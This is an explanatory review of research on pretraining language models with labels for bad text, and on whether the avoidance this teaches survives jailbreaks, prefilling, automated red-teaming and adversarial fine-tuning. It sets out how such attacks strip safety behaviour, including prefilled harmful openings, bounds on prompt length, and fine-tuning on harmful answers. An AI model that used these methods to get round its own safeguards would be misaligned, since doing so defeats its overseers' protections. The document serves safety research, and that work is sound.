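# Does avoidance learned from labelled bad text survive jailbreaks and later fine-tuning?

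## What label-conditioned avoidance is and what it means for it to hold

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it is trained to predict billions or trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. Developers then give the resulting base model a much shorter course of post-training (instruction, preference and safety training), during which most systems learn to refuse harmful requests. Label-conditioned avoidance moves part of that training into pretraining. Developers leave undesirable text in the pretraining data but label it by kind, so that the model can learn what such text is like and still not produce it. The experiments so far cover models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards.

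Standard pretraining trains a model to predict insults in the same way as recipes. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) list falsehoods, offensive comments, private details and buggy code among the things models learn this way. One remedy is to delete the bad text before training, but Korbak and colleagues object that this makes a model much less capable and that narrower data can also make it less robust. The usual remedy is to train against the bad text afterwards, but as Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Pretraining*, "alignment is not unlearning". Large models retain their training data, and they retain it more firmly as they grow.

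Labelling keeps bad text in the training data and attaches a condition to it. In one respect this is weaker than deletion, because a model that has learned to predict labelled insults has still learned insults. The method's usefulness therefore depends largely on whether the condition still holds when someone tries to defeat it.

### Four ways to put a label into pretraining

A document $x$ consists of $n$ passages $x^1,\dots,x^n$, which may be sentences or lines of code. A scoring program $R$ gives each passage a number, with higher being better, and a threshold $t$ separates good from bad, so the labels are only as accurate as the scorer. In the toxicity experiments of Korbak and colleagues, the scorer was an automatic classifier of toxic comments. A sentence counted as bad if the classifier gave it a probability of toxicity above roughly 0.06%, so "bad" included many sentences that were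 not outright abuse.

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to a piece of text, and $x^i_j$ for token $j$ of passage $i$. Standard pretraining maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j}\log \pi_\theta\big(x^i_j \mid \text{all earlier text}\big).$$

Suppose a document reads, "The bus was late again. The driver is a worthless idiot." Given the text up to "worthless", the model assigns "idiot" a probability of 0.2. That token contributes log 0.2, or about −1.61. Training can improve this figure only by raising the probability towards 1, just as it does for the words about the bus.

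**Conditional training** places a control token $c^i$, good or bad, before each passage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x)=\log \pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,\dots,c^n,x^n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(c^i\mid \text{earlier text})+\log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid c^i,\text{earlier text})\Big].$$

The right-hand side applies the chain rule of probability to separate two things the model learns: predicting what kind of sentence comes next, and writing a sentence that fits the token. Training still raises the probability of "idiot", but in a context where a bad token appears a few words earlier. Earlier work had put such tokens at the start of whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that marking individual sentences worked much better, and they left about 1% of sentences unmarked so that the model could still handle text without tokens.

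**Unlikelihood training** adds nothing to the text and puts the label into the objective instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x)=\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t}\log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid \text{earlier text})+\alpha\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\ \sum_{j}\log\Big(1-\pi_\theta(x^i_j\mid \text{earlier text})\Big).$$

Good sentences keep the ordinary term. In a bad sentence, if the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.2, that token contributes log(1 − 0.2), about −0.22, and training raises this value by pushing the probability towards 0. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is imprecise because it applies to every token in the bad sentence, including "The" and "driver".

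**Harmfulness tags** do not change the training objective. Maini and colleagues insert a special token at random positions in text that their scorer marks as unsafe, amounting to 5% of the text's length, and never insert it in safe text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method and describes the tag as ordinary text that the model predicts like any other. A well-fitted model should therefore give the tag about a 5% chance of coming next anywhere inside unsafe text and almost none elsewhere, so the tag's probability can be used to monitor harm as the text proceeds. The bus document is too short for 5% of its length to make one whole tag. In a longer text, a tag can appear well before the harmful words.

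**Safety verdicts** come at the end of a passage. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, cut documents into passages of up to about 100 words, run a small safety classifier over each, and insert its judgment after the passage: safe, or unsafe with the type of harm. An end-of-text marker follows every unsafe verdict, so that the model learns to stop there. The objective is again the standard one, applied to the longer text. With $v^i$ for the verdict, each passage contributes

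$$\log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid \text{earlier text})+\log \pi_\theta(v^i\mid x^i,\text{earlier text}).$$

Unlike the label in conditional training, which precedes the text and steers it, a verdict comes after the text. Training raises the probability of the insult itself, as it does for any other training text, so any avoidance has to come from the model detecting what it has written and stopping.

The table shows the bus document under each design. For the verdicts, each sentence counts as a separate passage, although in practice both would fit in one passage. The table includes one tag for illustration.

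| Design | The document in training | What the model needs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | The bus was late again. The driver is a worthless idiot. | Nothing |
| Conditional training | *(good token)* The bus was late again. *(bad token)* The driver is a worthless idiot. | A good token at the start, with the bad token blocked |
| Unlikelihood training | The same text as in standard pretraining, with the second sentence's tokens pushed down | Nothing |
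| Harmfulness tags | The bus was late *(tag)* again. The driver is a worthless idiot. | The SafeBeam decoder, for the full effect |
| Safety verdicts | The bus was late again. *(safe)* The driver is a worthless idiot. *(unsafe, type of harm, end of text)* | Ordinary decoding, after post-training in the same format |

The last column matters for durability because a good token or a special decoder protects only while whoever runs the model keeps it in place, and someone with a copy of the weights (the model's parameters) can leave it out. In conditional training, the operator puts the good token before the user's prompt and sets the probability of the bad token to zero at every step. SafeBeam is a decoding method, which means it chooses the output from the model's probabilities. It drops candidate continuations after which the model predicts a harmfulness tag, and Li and colleagues judge the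 tags much less effective without it. The verdicts in Li and colleagues' own method work with ordinary decoding, but post-training has to continue the verdicts, including one about the user's request at the start of each reply.

### Changed inputs and changed weights

"Robust" covers two different tests. In the first, the weights stay fixed and the attacker controls only the model's input. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A GCG attack finds the wording by automated optimisation against the model, and a prefilling attack starts the model's reply with compliant words. Korbak and colleagues used a milder attack, automated red-teaming, in which another language model proposes prompts and builds on those that drew the worst responses.

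The other test trains the model further, which changes its weights. Li and colleagues rank this as harder to defend against than any attack on the input. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data, typically GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measures how much safety the model loses by accident. Adversarial fine-tuning uses harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and measures how well avoidance survives deliberate attempts to remove it. Passing the benign test is weak evidence that a model would pass the adversarial one, because arithmetic exercises may leave avoidance intact simply by having little to do with it, whereas harmful answers train the model directly against it.

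Whether avoidance holds also depends on who controls the model. Li and colleagues assume a closed service whose attackers can reach the model only through its prompting and fine-tuning interfaces. The provider can then use replay, which mixes some earlier safety data into the customer's training set, and can decide how each conversation is formatted before the model receives it. Neither safeguard is available once the weights are public, so a finding that avoidance "survives fine-tuning" under the provider's control does not carry over to open-weight models.

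### What the two measures count

The older experiments report a misalignment score. To compute it, Korbak and colleagues draw 4,096 samples from a model, score each with the detector and average the results. The detector scores toxicity as a probability between 0 and 1, personal information as the number of items found per character, and code as the number of violations of a Python style guide per character, so scores can't be compared between tasks. For red-teaming, they average the scores of the model's responses to adversarial prompts. The same detector also labelled the training text, so a model that had learned which bad text the detector misses would look better than it is.

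The later experiments report attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that yield a harmful response. A judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases or another language model, decides whether each attack succeeded, so what the rate measures depends on the judge. Li and colleagues report one rate for replies that contain no recognisable refusal and another for replies that help with the harmful request. A rambling, useless answer counts as a successful attack under the first measure but may not under the second.

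A misalignment score and an attack success rate cannot be converted into each other. If one model scores 0.01 for toxicity on every output, and another scores 0 on ninety-nine outputs and 1 on the hundredth, their misalignment scores are identical. But if a judge counts anything above 0.5 as harmful, the first model has a success rate of 0% and the second has 1%. The misalignment score also measures rude or careless text, while the attack success rate measures compliance with dangerous requests, so a misalignment score of 0.001 cannot show that a model is safer than one with a success rate of 8%.

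Two attack success rates may not be comparable either. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask that both rates estimate comparable quantities and that both estimate them accurately, and they show published comparisons failing on each count. Their framework covers attacks through prompts and leaves fine-tuning out, but most of it carries over. The number of attempts is the simplest trap. If a request succeeds with probability $p$ on one try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries is

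$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, the number of samples per request in one study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine, the chance of at least one success is 98%. They also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with a reputation for safety, fifty times each at a high randomness setting. They counted at least one success on 83% of the requests.

Judge error is less visible. If $a$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

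$$\text{TPR}\cdot a+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both, but with different kinds of mistake. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. This could well affect labelled models, whose replies sometimes break off early or carry a verdict in the middle, which is not what most judges were built to read.

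### What a fair comparison with post-training holds equal

The claim that avoidance learned from early labels lasts longer than avoidance learned in later safety training is about timing. A difference between models can be attributed to timing only if they were trained on the same text with the same amount of feedback, and tested with the same decoding method and attack budget. Existing experiments only partly meet these conditions.

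Korbak and colleagues controlled well for the text. They took models partway through standard pretraining and added labels to the remaining 50% or 10% of the data, keeping the batches and their order the same. But the amount of feedback differed. The fully labelled model saw labels throughout about 3.3 billion tokens, and the late starters for only about 1.66 billion or 300 million. Those late shares are large compared with the fine-tuning budgets of 0.1% to 1.6% that Korbak and colleagues cite as ordinary practice, but a gap between early and late labels may still reflect the amount of labelled data as much as the timing. Sam and colleagues face the same problem when they vary the starting point of a fixed set of interventions, since models that start at different times see different amounts of safety data. They reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, which helps but does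 not remove the confound. Li and colleagues compare verdicts in both stages with verdicts in post-training alone. This isolates what the pretraining verdicts add, but the model trained with verdicts in both stages also sees far more of them. A cleaner test would give both models the same number of labelled tokens and vary only when in training they appear.

Training the compared models on the same text also separates the effect of the labels from the effect of other changes to the data. Maini and colleagues combined their tags with rewritten versions of harmful pages, dialogues that model refusal, and moral-education texts. They kept post-training nearly identical across models, except for some tagged examples given to the models already trained with the tag. Even so, comparing the whole recipe with standard pretraining cannot show how much the tags contributed.

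The decoding method can change how the models rank. In Sam and colleagues' experiments, the best time to introduce the interventions depends on whether SafeBeam is on. A model that never saw a tag cannot use SafeBeam, so comparing a tagged model using SafeBeam with an untagged one using ordinary sampling compares a model plus a defence with a model alone. Reporting ordinary decoding results for both models, and SafeBeam results separately, avoids this problem.

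The attack budget covers attempts per request, optimisation steps, and the quantity of fine-tuning data. Sam and colleagues run the GCG search afresh against each model, which is right because wording tuned to one model may fail on another for reasons unrelated to safety. The budget should also account for defences used during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues mixed a few earlier training examples into every model's fine-tuning data, but they changed the prompt format only for the verdict model, so that the prompt starts the verdict for it.

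Sample size limits all of these comparisons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier statistical work on the wide error margins of small evaluations. If a model gives no harmful response to 100 independent requests, its true rate of harmful responses could still be nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a difference of one or two percentage points between two low rates may be due to chance.

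## What theory predicts about prompts and later training

Some limits of label-conditioned avoidance follow from probability alone, so they would apply even to a model with no training error. Others depend on where in a text the training signal falls and on how much data the model learned each habit from. The theory of this second group is newer and fits real models only loosely.

### How far a good token can protect

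Conditional training teaches a model to reproduce the statistics of its labelled data. After a good token and a given prompt, a perfectly trained model therefore writes bad passages exactly as often as they occurred under a good label, in that context, in the training text. Bayes' rule gives the frequency:

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{good token, prompt})=\frac{P(\text{good token}\mid\text{bad})\;P(\text{bad}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{good token}\mid\text{prompt})}.$$

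"Bad" here means truly bad, whatever label the scorer gave. The term P(good token | bad) leaves out the prompt, which assumes that the scorer's mistakes do not depend on it. All the leakage comes from bad passages labelled good, because without them the numerator would be zero and no prompt could make the model produce bad text.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the scorer labels 2% of bad passages good and 1% of clean passages bad. Take a prompt after which 1.4% of passages would be bad without any token. This is roughly the everyday case: Korbak and colleagues measured an average toxicity score of 0.0141 for unprompted text from their standard model, although an average score is not quite a share of bad passages. The denominator adds up the bad passages that received a good label and the clean ones that kept theirs:

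$$\frac{0.02\times 0.014}{0.02\times 0.014+0.99\times 0.986}=\frac{0.00028}{0.97642}\approx 0.03\%.$$

The table below shows the results of the same calculation for more extreme prompts. The last column is the first multiplied by 2%, which is how often a passage would be both bad and missed by the scorer.

| Bad passages without the token | Bad passages after the good token | Reduction | Bad and missed by the scorer |
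|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.03% | 49-fold | 0.03% |
| 60% | 2.9% | 20-fold | 1.2% |
| 95% | 27.7% | 3.4-fold | 1.9% |
| 99% | 66.7% | 1.5-fold | 2.0% |

In every row, the good token divides the odds of bad text (the probability that it occurs over the probability that it does not) by 0.99/0.02 = 49.5. This makes bad text much less likely, proportionally, when it is already rare, but barely changes its probability when it is nearly certain. The protection weakens because the model has to write something, and when a prompt leaves little clean text to choose from, mislabelled bad passages make up a larger share of the text that was labelled good.

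An operator could avoid this by letting the model choose between the two tokens and ending the reply whenever it chose the bad one. Bad passages could then never exceed 2% of replies (last column), but on the 95% prompt, about 93% of replies would end at that token. Safety verdicts stop a reply in a similar way, though only after the bad passage.

Real models could do worse than the table for two reasons, and the first is training error. Korbak and colleagues used the same detector to label the training text and to score the model's output, so every label was correct by that detector's standard. A perfect model would therefore have written only sentences that scored below the threshold of about 0.0006. Their conditional model averaged 0.0011. They scored whole samples rather than single sentences, which may explain some of the difference, but incomplete learning probably explains some of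 it too.

The other is the assumption about the scorer. A classifier that misses 2% of bad text overall may miss far more of some kinds, such as insults in slang or code words. If a prompt leads towards a kind of text that the scorer misses 20% of the time, the result for the 60% case rises from 2.9% to about 23%. An attacker could find such prompts without knowing anything about the scorer, because a search that keeps whichever prompts work would tend to move towards them.

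### Whether some prompt can always bring the behaviour out

The table takes the strength of the prompt as given. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask how strong a prompt can get. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component:

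$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+ .$$

The weight α measures how prominent the bad behaviour is before anyone prompts the model. A prompt $s$ changes the weights, again by Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds of the ill-behaved component after } s=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}.$$

Text that is much likelier under the ill-behaved component shifts the model towards it. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components always differ by more than some amount β per sentence, however long the text already is. Each further sentence typical of the ill-behaved component then multiplies the odds by roughly $e^{\beta}$ or more, and no positive α is small enough to withstand this indefinitely. Their first theorem states that a suitable prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of

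$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

After that prompt, the model's average score is less than γ + ε, where γ is a negative upper bound on the ill-behaved component's own average score. For LLaMA-family models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of one to seven sentences. The length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences when β is 5.

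Any model can be written as a mixture, so the argument depends on its other assumptions. The ill-behaved component must stay bad on average after every possible prompt, and it must stay distinguishable at every length. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so it does not guarantee a long, usable harmful answer. Its proof draws the prompt from the ill-behaved component, which no attacker can access. Wolf and colleagues instead drew prompts from a model they had fine-tuned towards the bad behaviour, and found that Llama 2 13B Chat began to behave badly after a few sentences. They tested traits and opinions (agreeableness and hostility to immigration), which are quite different from dangerous instructions.

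In conditional training, the good token divides the odds by 49.5, which subtracts 3.9 from their logarithm, while one sentence of hostile prompt adds about 5 even at the low end of the LLaMA estimates. More hostile sentences can raise the total without limit, but repeating the good token before each new sentence doesn't increase its effect, because each token describes only its own sentence. Wolf and colleagues prove a related result, that the length of prompt sufficient to overcome instructions placed before the user's text grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. A good token is as short as a prefix can be. Picking the best of $n$ replies adds only log $n$ inside the bracket. SafeBeam also selects among candidates and may face a similar limit, though the theorem does not cover it.

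Labelling deliberately keeps a distinct bad mode in the model, which could be a disadvantage compared with deleting the bad text. A labelled model meets the theorem's assumptions more clearly than a model that never saw bad text. But deletion may not remove the behaviour. In a synthetic medical world, Li and colleagues removed every example of the one kind of content they defined as harmful, and prefilling attacks still succeeded 30.6% of the time because the model had inferred the harmful answers from harmless facts. Under the elicitation argument, labelling has no special disadvantage compared with ordinary post-training, since a post-trained model has usually learned from the same bad text without labels.

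β could differ between a labelled model and its unlabelled twin. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times smaller in a pretrained model than in the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. Labels might also make it easier to single out, because they teach the model to tell good text from bad. Measuring β in both models would show whether they do.

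### Why post-training may reach only the first words

Post-trained models have another weakness that labelling bad text might avoid. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. Safety training had mostly changed the models' predictions for the first few tokens and left later predictions largely unchanged.

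Changing only the opening words of its replies can make a base model look much safer. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so post-training can succeed by only making the opening words of a refusal more likely. Usual training methods do little to discourage this shortcut. People who write example replies for training do not start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful openings that would be penalised.

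Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive the effect from the mathematics of training. When training raises the probability $q$ of a token, the push on that token's raw score is proportional to $1-q$, so tokens the model already predicts well get almost no push. Suppose the model is being trained to reply "I cannot help with that" to a harmful request. The base model gives "I" a probability of 2% after the request, but gives "that" 95% after "I cannot help with". The push is then 0.98 on "I" and 0.05 on "that".

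In the general version, Lyu and colleagues assume a position $t_c$ in the reply after which the base model gives every next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They then show that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\text{request, reply so far})\big\|<C\sqrt{2\epsilon}\qquad\text{for all } t>t_c,$$

where $C$ bounds how strongly the raw scores respond to the parameters. Late in a reply, in other words, the predictions barely respond to small changes in the parameters. The result covers both supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour one reply over another. If the training steps are small enough, late tokens stay predictable after each update, so the next update also falls mostly on the opening.

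Real models only partly meet that assumption. Lyu and colleagues tested two Llama base models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off. They argue that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended language, but such values are far from certainty, and at ε = 0.5 the bound no longer excludes anything. The derivation therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size. Young (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, by proving that the training signal concentrates where a reply's harmfulness is decided and vanishes after that.

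Shallowness does not seem to be inevitable, however. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged preference training that suppressed the text between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. Shallowness may therefore come from the usual training recipes rather than from post-training itself, although *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats it as normal in current models.

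Harmfulness tags and safety verdicts recur throughout a document, so they should train avoidance at every depth. A model cannot predict a verdict well until it has learned to judge the passage, and Lyu and colleagues' argument implies that the push from training stays large until then, wherever the verdict appears. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers indirect support from ordinary chat models. When the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted partway through a reply, the model's internal safety signal is much clearer at the marker than at the reply's own words. This also suggests that post-trained models detect more harm deep in a reply than they act on.

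Conditional training has no such advantage within a sentence. If the prompt ends with "The driver is a worthless", the sentence is almost certainly bad already, so P(bad | prompt) is close to 1 and the good token has almost no effect until the next sentence. Base models have no separate assistant turn, so any prompt that breaks off mid-sentence acts as a prefilled opening.

### Why fine-tuned models drift back

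Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, sort earlier explanations of why fine-tuning weakens alignment into accounts of gradient geometry and accounts of a shift in the model's outputs. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, belong with the latter, and their explanation rests on the volume of data. They treat a model as a compression program: text that it predicts well takes fewer bits to store, and several datasets compete for its limited capacity. Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be a large pretraining set, $\mathcal{D}_2$ a much smaller alignment set and $\mathcal{D}_3$ a still smaller set of later fine-tuning data. Write $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for how poorly the model compresses the first two, adjusted so that they are comparable. As $\mathcal{D}_3$ grows, both get worse, at rates related by

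$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}\ll 1,\quad k=\frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}\gg 1 .$$

The symbol Θ means "equal up to constant factors". With 100 billion pretraining tokens and 100 million alignment tokens, $k$ is 1,000, so the model loses its fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

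They acknowledge one weak point, the assumption that text probabilities follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution. A more important weakness for labels is that the theorem treats the three datasets as if the model compressed them together, in no order, whereas real fine-tuning comes last and can overwrite what came before. The theorem therefore gives labels an advantage when there are more of them, but not when they come earlier in training.

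Ji and colleagues' experiments are more direct. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies (or, in a parallel test, favourable film reviews), and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster before the decline slowed, and they ended up less safe than models given fewer. The pattern was stronger in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama models with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). Unsafe examples would make any model less safe, so the fall alone can't show that the models were returning to their pretraining distribution. The slowing of the decline and the stronger pattern with more pretraining are better evidence of that.

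They also trained later checkpoints of a fine-tuning run towards the outputs of earlier ones, and the reverse. Training towards the earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the difference was very small (0.1719 versus 0.1721).

If labels are used throughout pretraining, the model learns avoidance from the large dataset, whose effects elasticity predicts will be harder to undo. A model that drifts back towards its pretraining distribution therefore drifts towards avoidance. But that distribution also includes the bad text. Pretraining makes the link between label and text durable, so a model that returns to it can still write clean sentences after a good token and insults after a bad one. The theorem doesn't determine which it will write when no label is present.

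Later training data usually has no labels, and the gradient argument suggests that this affects the designs differently. A model trained with safety verdicts assigns a high probability to a verdict at the end of each passage. Fine-tuning text without verdicts has an ordinary word there instead. The model gave that word a probability near zero, so the gradient that makes the word more likely and the verdict less likely is close to its maximum. Even fine-tuning on school arithmetic would directly train the model not to give verdicts. Harmfulness tags should survive better, because a tagged model already predicts almost no tags in safe text, and untagged arithmetic is consistent with that. Conditional training probably falls in between. Its models predict a token before nearly every sentence, but fine-tuning could make the rare unmarked sentences of their pretraining the default way of writing.

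### Predictions that experiments can test

- As prompts grow more extreme, a labelled model's proportional advantage over a standard one should shrink while the ratio of their odds stays roughly constant. Testing this takes the share of bad replies at each level of attack. If the odds ratio falls as well, attackers are probably exploiting the scorer's mistakes or gaps in the training.
- A harmful opening supplied by the attacker should defeat conditional training until the end of the sentence, and should defeat most post-trained models for longer. A model with safety verdicts should stop at the end of the passage.
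- Harmless fine-tuning data without labels should damage verdicts more than tags. Putting verdicts into the same data should prevent most of the damage.
- Under adversarial fine-tuning, labelled and standard models should both return to harmful output quickly, since both learned it in pretraining. If labelled models hold out much longer, the labels have done more than install a switch.
- With the number of labelled tokens held equal, labels placed early and labels placed late should last about equally well if volume is what counts. A lasting advantage for early labels would need an explanation that elasticity does not supply.
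- Avoidance added in post-training should become easier to undo as models and their pretraining data grow, which would make labels in pretraining more valuable at larger scales. Ji and colleagues tested this trend only up to 7 billion parameters, and without labels.

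## Automated red-teaming of small models pretrained with preference labels

The claim that labels in pretraining make avoidance hard to defeat began with Korbak and colleagues. They trained small models from scratch with several kinds of feedback, attacked each one with prompts written by another language model, and repeated the comparison with models that received feedback only late in training. The labelled models did much better on average, but results against the most effective prompts were mixed. The experiments provide almost no evidence about whether avoidance survives later fine-tuning.

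### Three tasks and five ways to use feedback

Korbak and colleagues trained separate models for each of three tasks. Each model had the same architecture as GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. They trained each on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the amount that makes the best use of computing power at that size.

| Task | Training text | Detector | When conditional training marks a passage bad |
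|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments | Probability of toxicity above 0.00056 |
| Personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Scrubadub, which combines pattern matching with name recognition | Any item found |
| Python style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | pycodestyle, a style checker | Any violation |

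These labels were strict. Scrubadub looks for names of people, places and organisations as well as phone numbers and login details, so "The mayor of Paris resigned" would normally count as bad. The researchers later said that only about the safest 5% of sentences received the good token, probably referring to the toxicity task. This strict cutoff keeps most real abuse out of the good category, but it also means that most of the text given the bad token was ordinary prose. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes a parallel design that attaches toxicity scores to 2,000-token samples, and its filtering baseline removes only text that scores above 0.5. The two designs use different classifiers, so their thresholds are not directly comparable, but "toxic" clearly had a much broader meaning in the experiments described here.

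Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training and unlikelihood training with three other methods that use the detector's scores. Filtering drops documents whose average score is poor and repeats the remaining ones until the token budget runs out. Reward-weighted regression keeps all the text but multiplies each passage's contribution to the objective by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the passage's score and $\beta$ controls how much the score matters. On toxicity, $R$ is minus the probability of toxicity and $\beta$ was 1, so the most toxic sentence possible still counted 37% ($e^{-1}$) as much as a perfectly clean one. Advantage-weighted regression is similar, but its weight depends on the difference between a passage's score and the model's own running estimate of that score.

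Without a prompt, the standard model's average toxicity score was 0.0141 and the conditional model's was 0.0011, about 13 times lower. Drops of this size also appeared in the worst samples, for instance in the expected maximum score among 25 samples. Filtering was the only method that beat conditional training on the average score, and it did so only on Python style. Scores for both methods kept falling throughout training, so more labelled data would probably have lowered them further.

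A model that can barely write can easily avoid bad text, so Korbak and colleagues also measured ability. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the conditional models were slightly more accurate than the standard ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the conditional model did worse than the standard one. On the more lenient HumanEval measure, which allows 100 attempts per problem, only filtering closed the gap.

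### How the attack measured robustness

The attacker was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Each trial began with a pool of prompts. For toxicity these came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and for the other tasks the researchers wrote them by hand. The target model responded 512 times to each prompt $a$, and the detector's average became the prompt's score:

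$$u(a)=\frac{1}{512}\sum_{j=1}^{512}\text{score}(x_j),\qquad x_j\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid a).$$

InstructGPT then received four prompts from the pool, with high-scoring prompts more likely to be picked, and wrote twenty new ones. Ten rounds of this produced 200 new prompts and more than 100,000 scored responses. Korbak and colleagues ran ten such trials for each model and task. They measured robustness mainly by the average score of all prompts in the pool. A slower rise from round to round meant a more robust model.

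This average measures how well a typical hostile prompt works. An attacker who needs only one success cares more about the most effective prompt in the pool, and a model with a good average can still do badly on that prompt.

The search also pressed harder on some models than on others. Korbak and colleagues chose its settings to maximise the scores of the standard model, so it may suit that model best. More importantly, the probability of picking a prompt as an example was proportional to

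$$\exp\big(u(a)/\beta\big),$$

with a separate $\beta$ from the one in reward-weighted regression, fixed at 0.1 for toxicity. The best prompt against the standard model scored 0.96, which made it about 15,000 times as likely to be picked as a prompt that scored zero. Against the conditional model the best prompt scored 0.16, and its advantage was only fivefold. Against the unlikelihood model the best prompt scored 0.008, for an advantage of 8%, so the search was choosing its examples almost at random. A model that gave low scores at the start therefore faced a weaker search afterwards, and some of the measured robustness on toxicity may come from this.

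The other two tasks did not have this problem. They used a $\beta$ of 0.001, so a difference of 0.01 between two prompts' scores made the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as likely to be picked, whichever model was under attack.

### Lower averages, but not always a better worst case

Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. After ten rounds of red-teaming, the conditionally trained model's average scores on toxicity and personal information were up to ten times lower than the standard model's. Every method that used feedback was significantly more robust than standard pretraining, except unlikelihood training on personal information. Filtering puts no labels in the text and did about as well as conditional training, so this kind of robustness does not depend on them. The advantage of labels over filtering is that the model still learns from all the data.

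Scores kept rising through the tenth round with no clear plateau, so ten rounds give only a lower limit on what a longer search would find. Korbak and colleagues conclude that an attacker with access only to the prompt can exploit every one of the models.

They also published the most effective prompts from the search, with their average scores:

| Task | Best prompt against the standard model | Best prompt against the conditional model | Unit |
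|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 | Probability of toxicity |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 | Items per character of the response |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 | Violations per character of prompt and response together |

The conditional model did worse than the standard one on two of the three tasks. These are individual examples without margins of error, so a single effective prompt found by chance could explain a gap. But on personal information, the second- and third-best prompts against the conditional model (0.058 and 0.054) also scored higher than every prompt listed for the standard model.

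The Python result means little because the detector scored the prompt along with the response. The top prompt against the conditional model was a line of assignments joined by semicolons, which breaks the style guide many times before the model writes anything.

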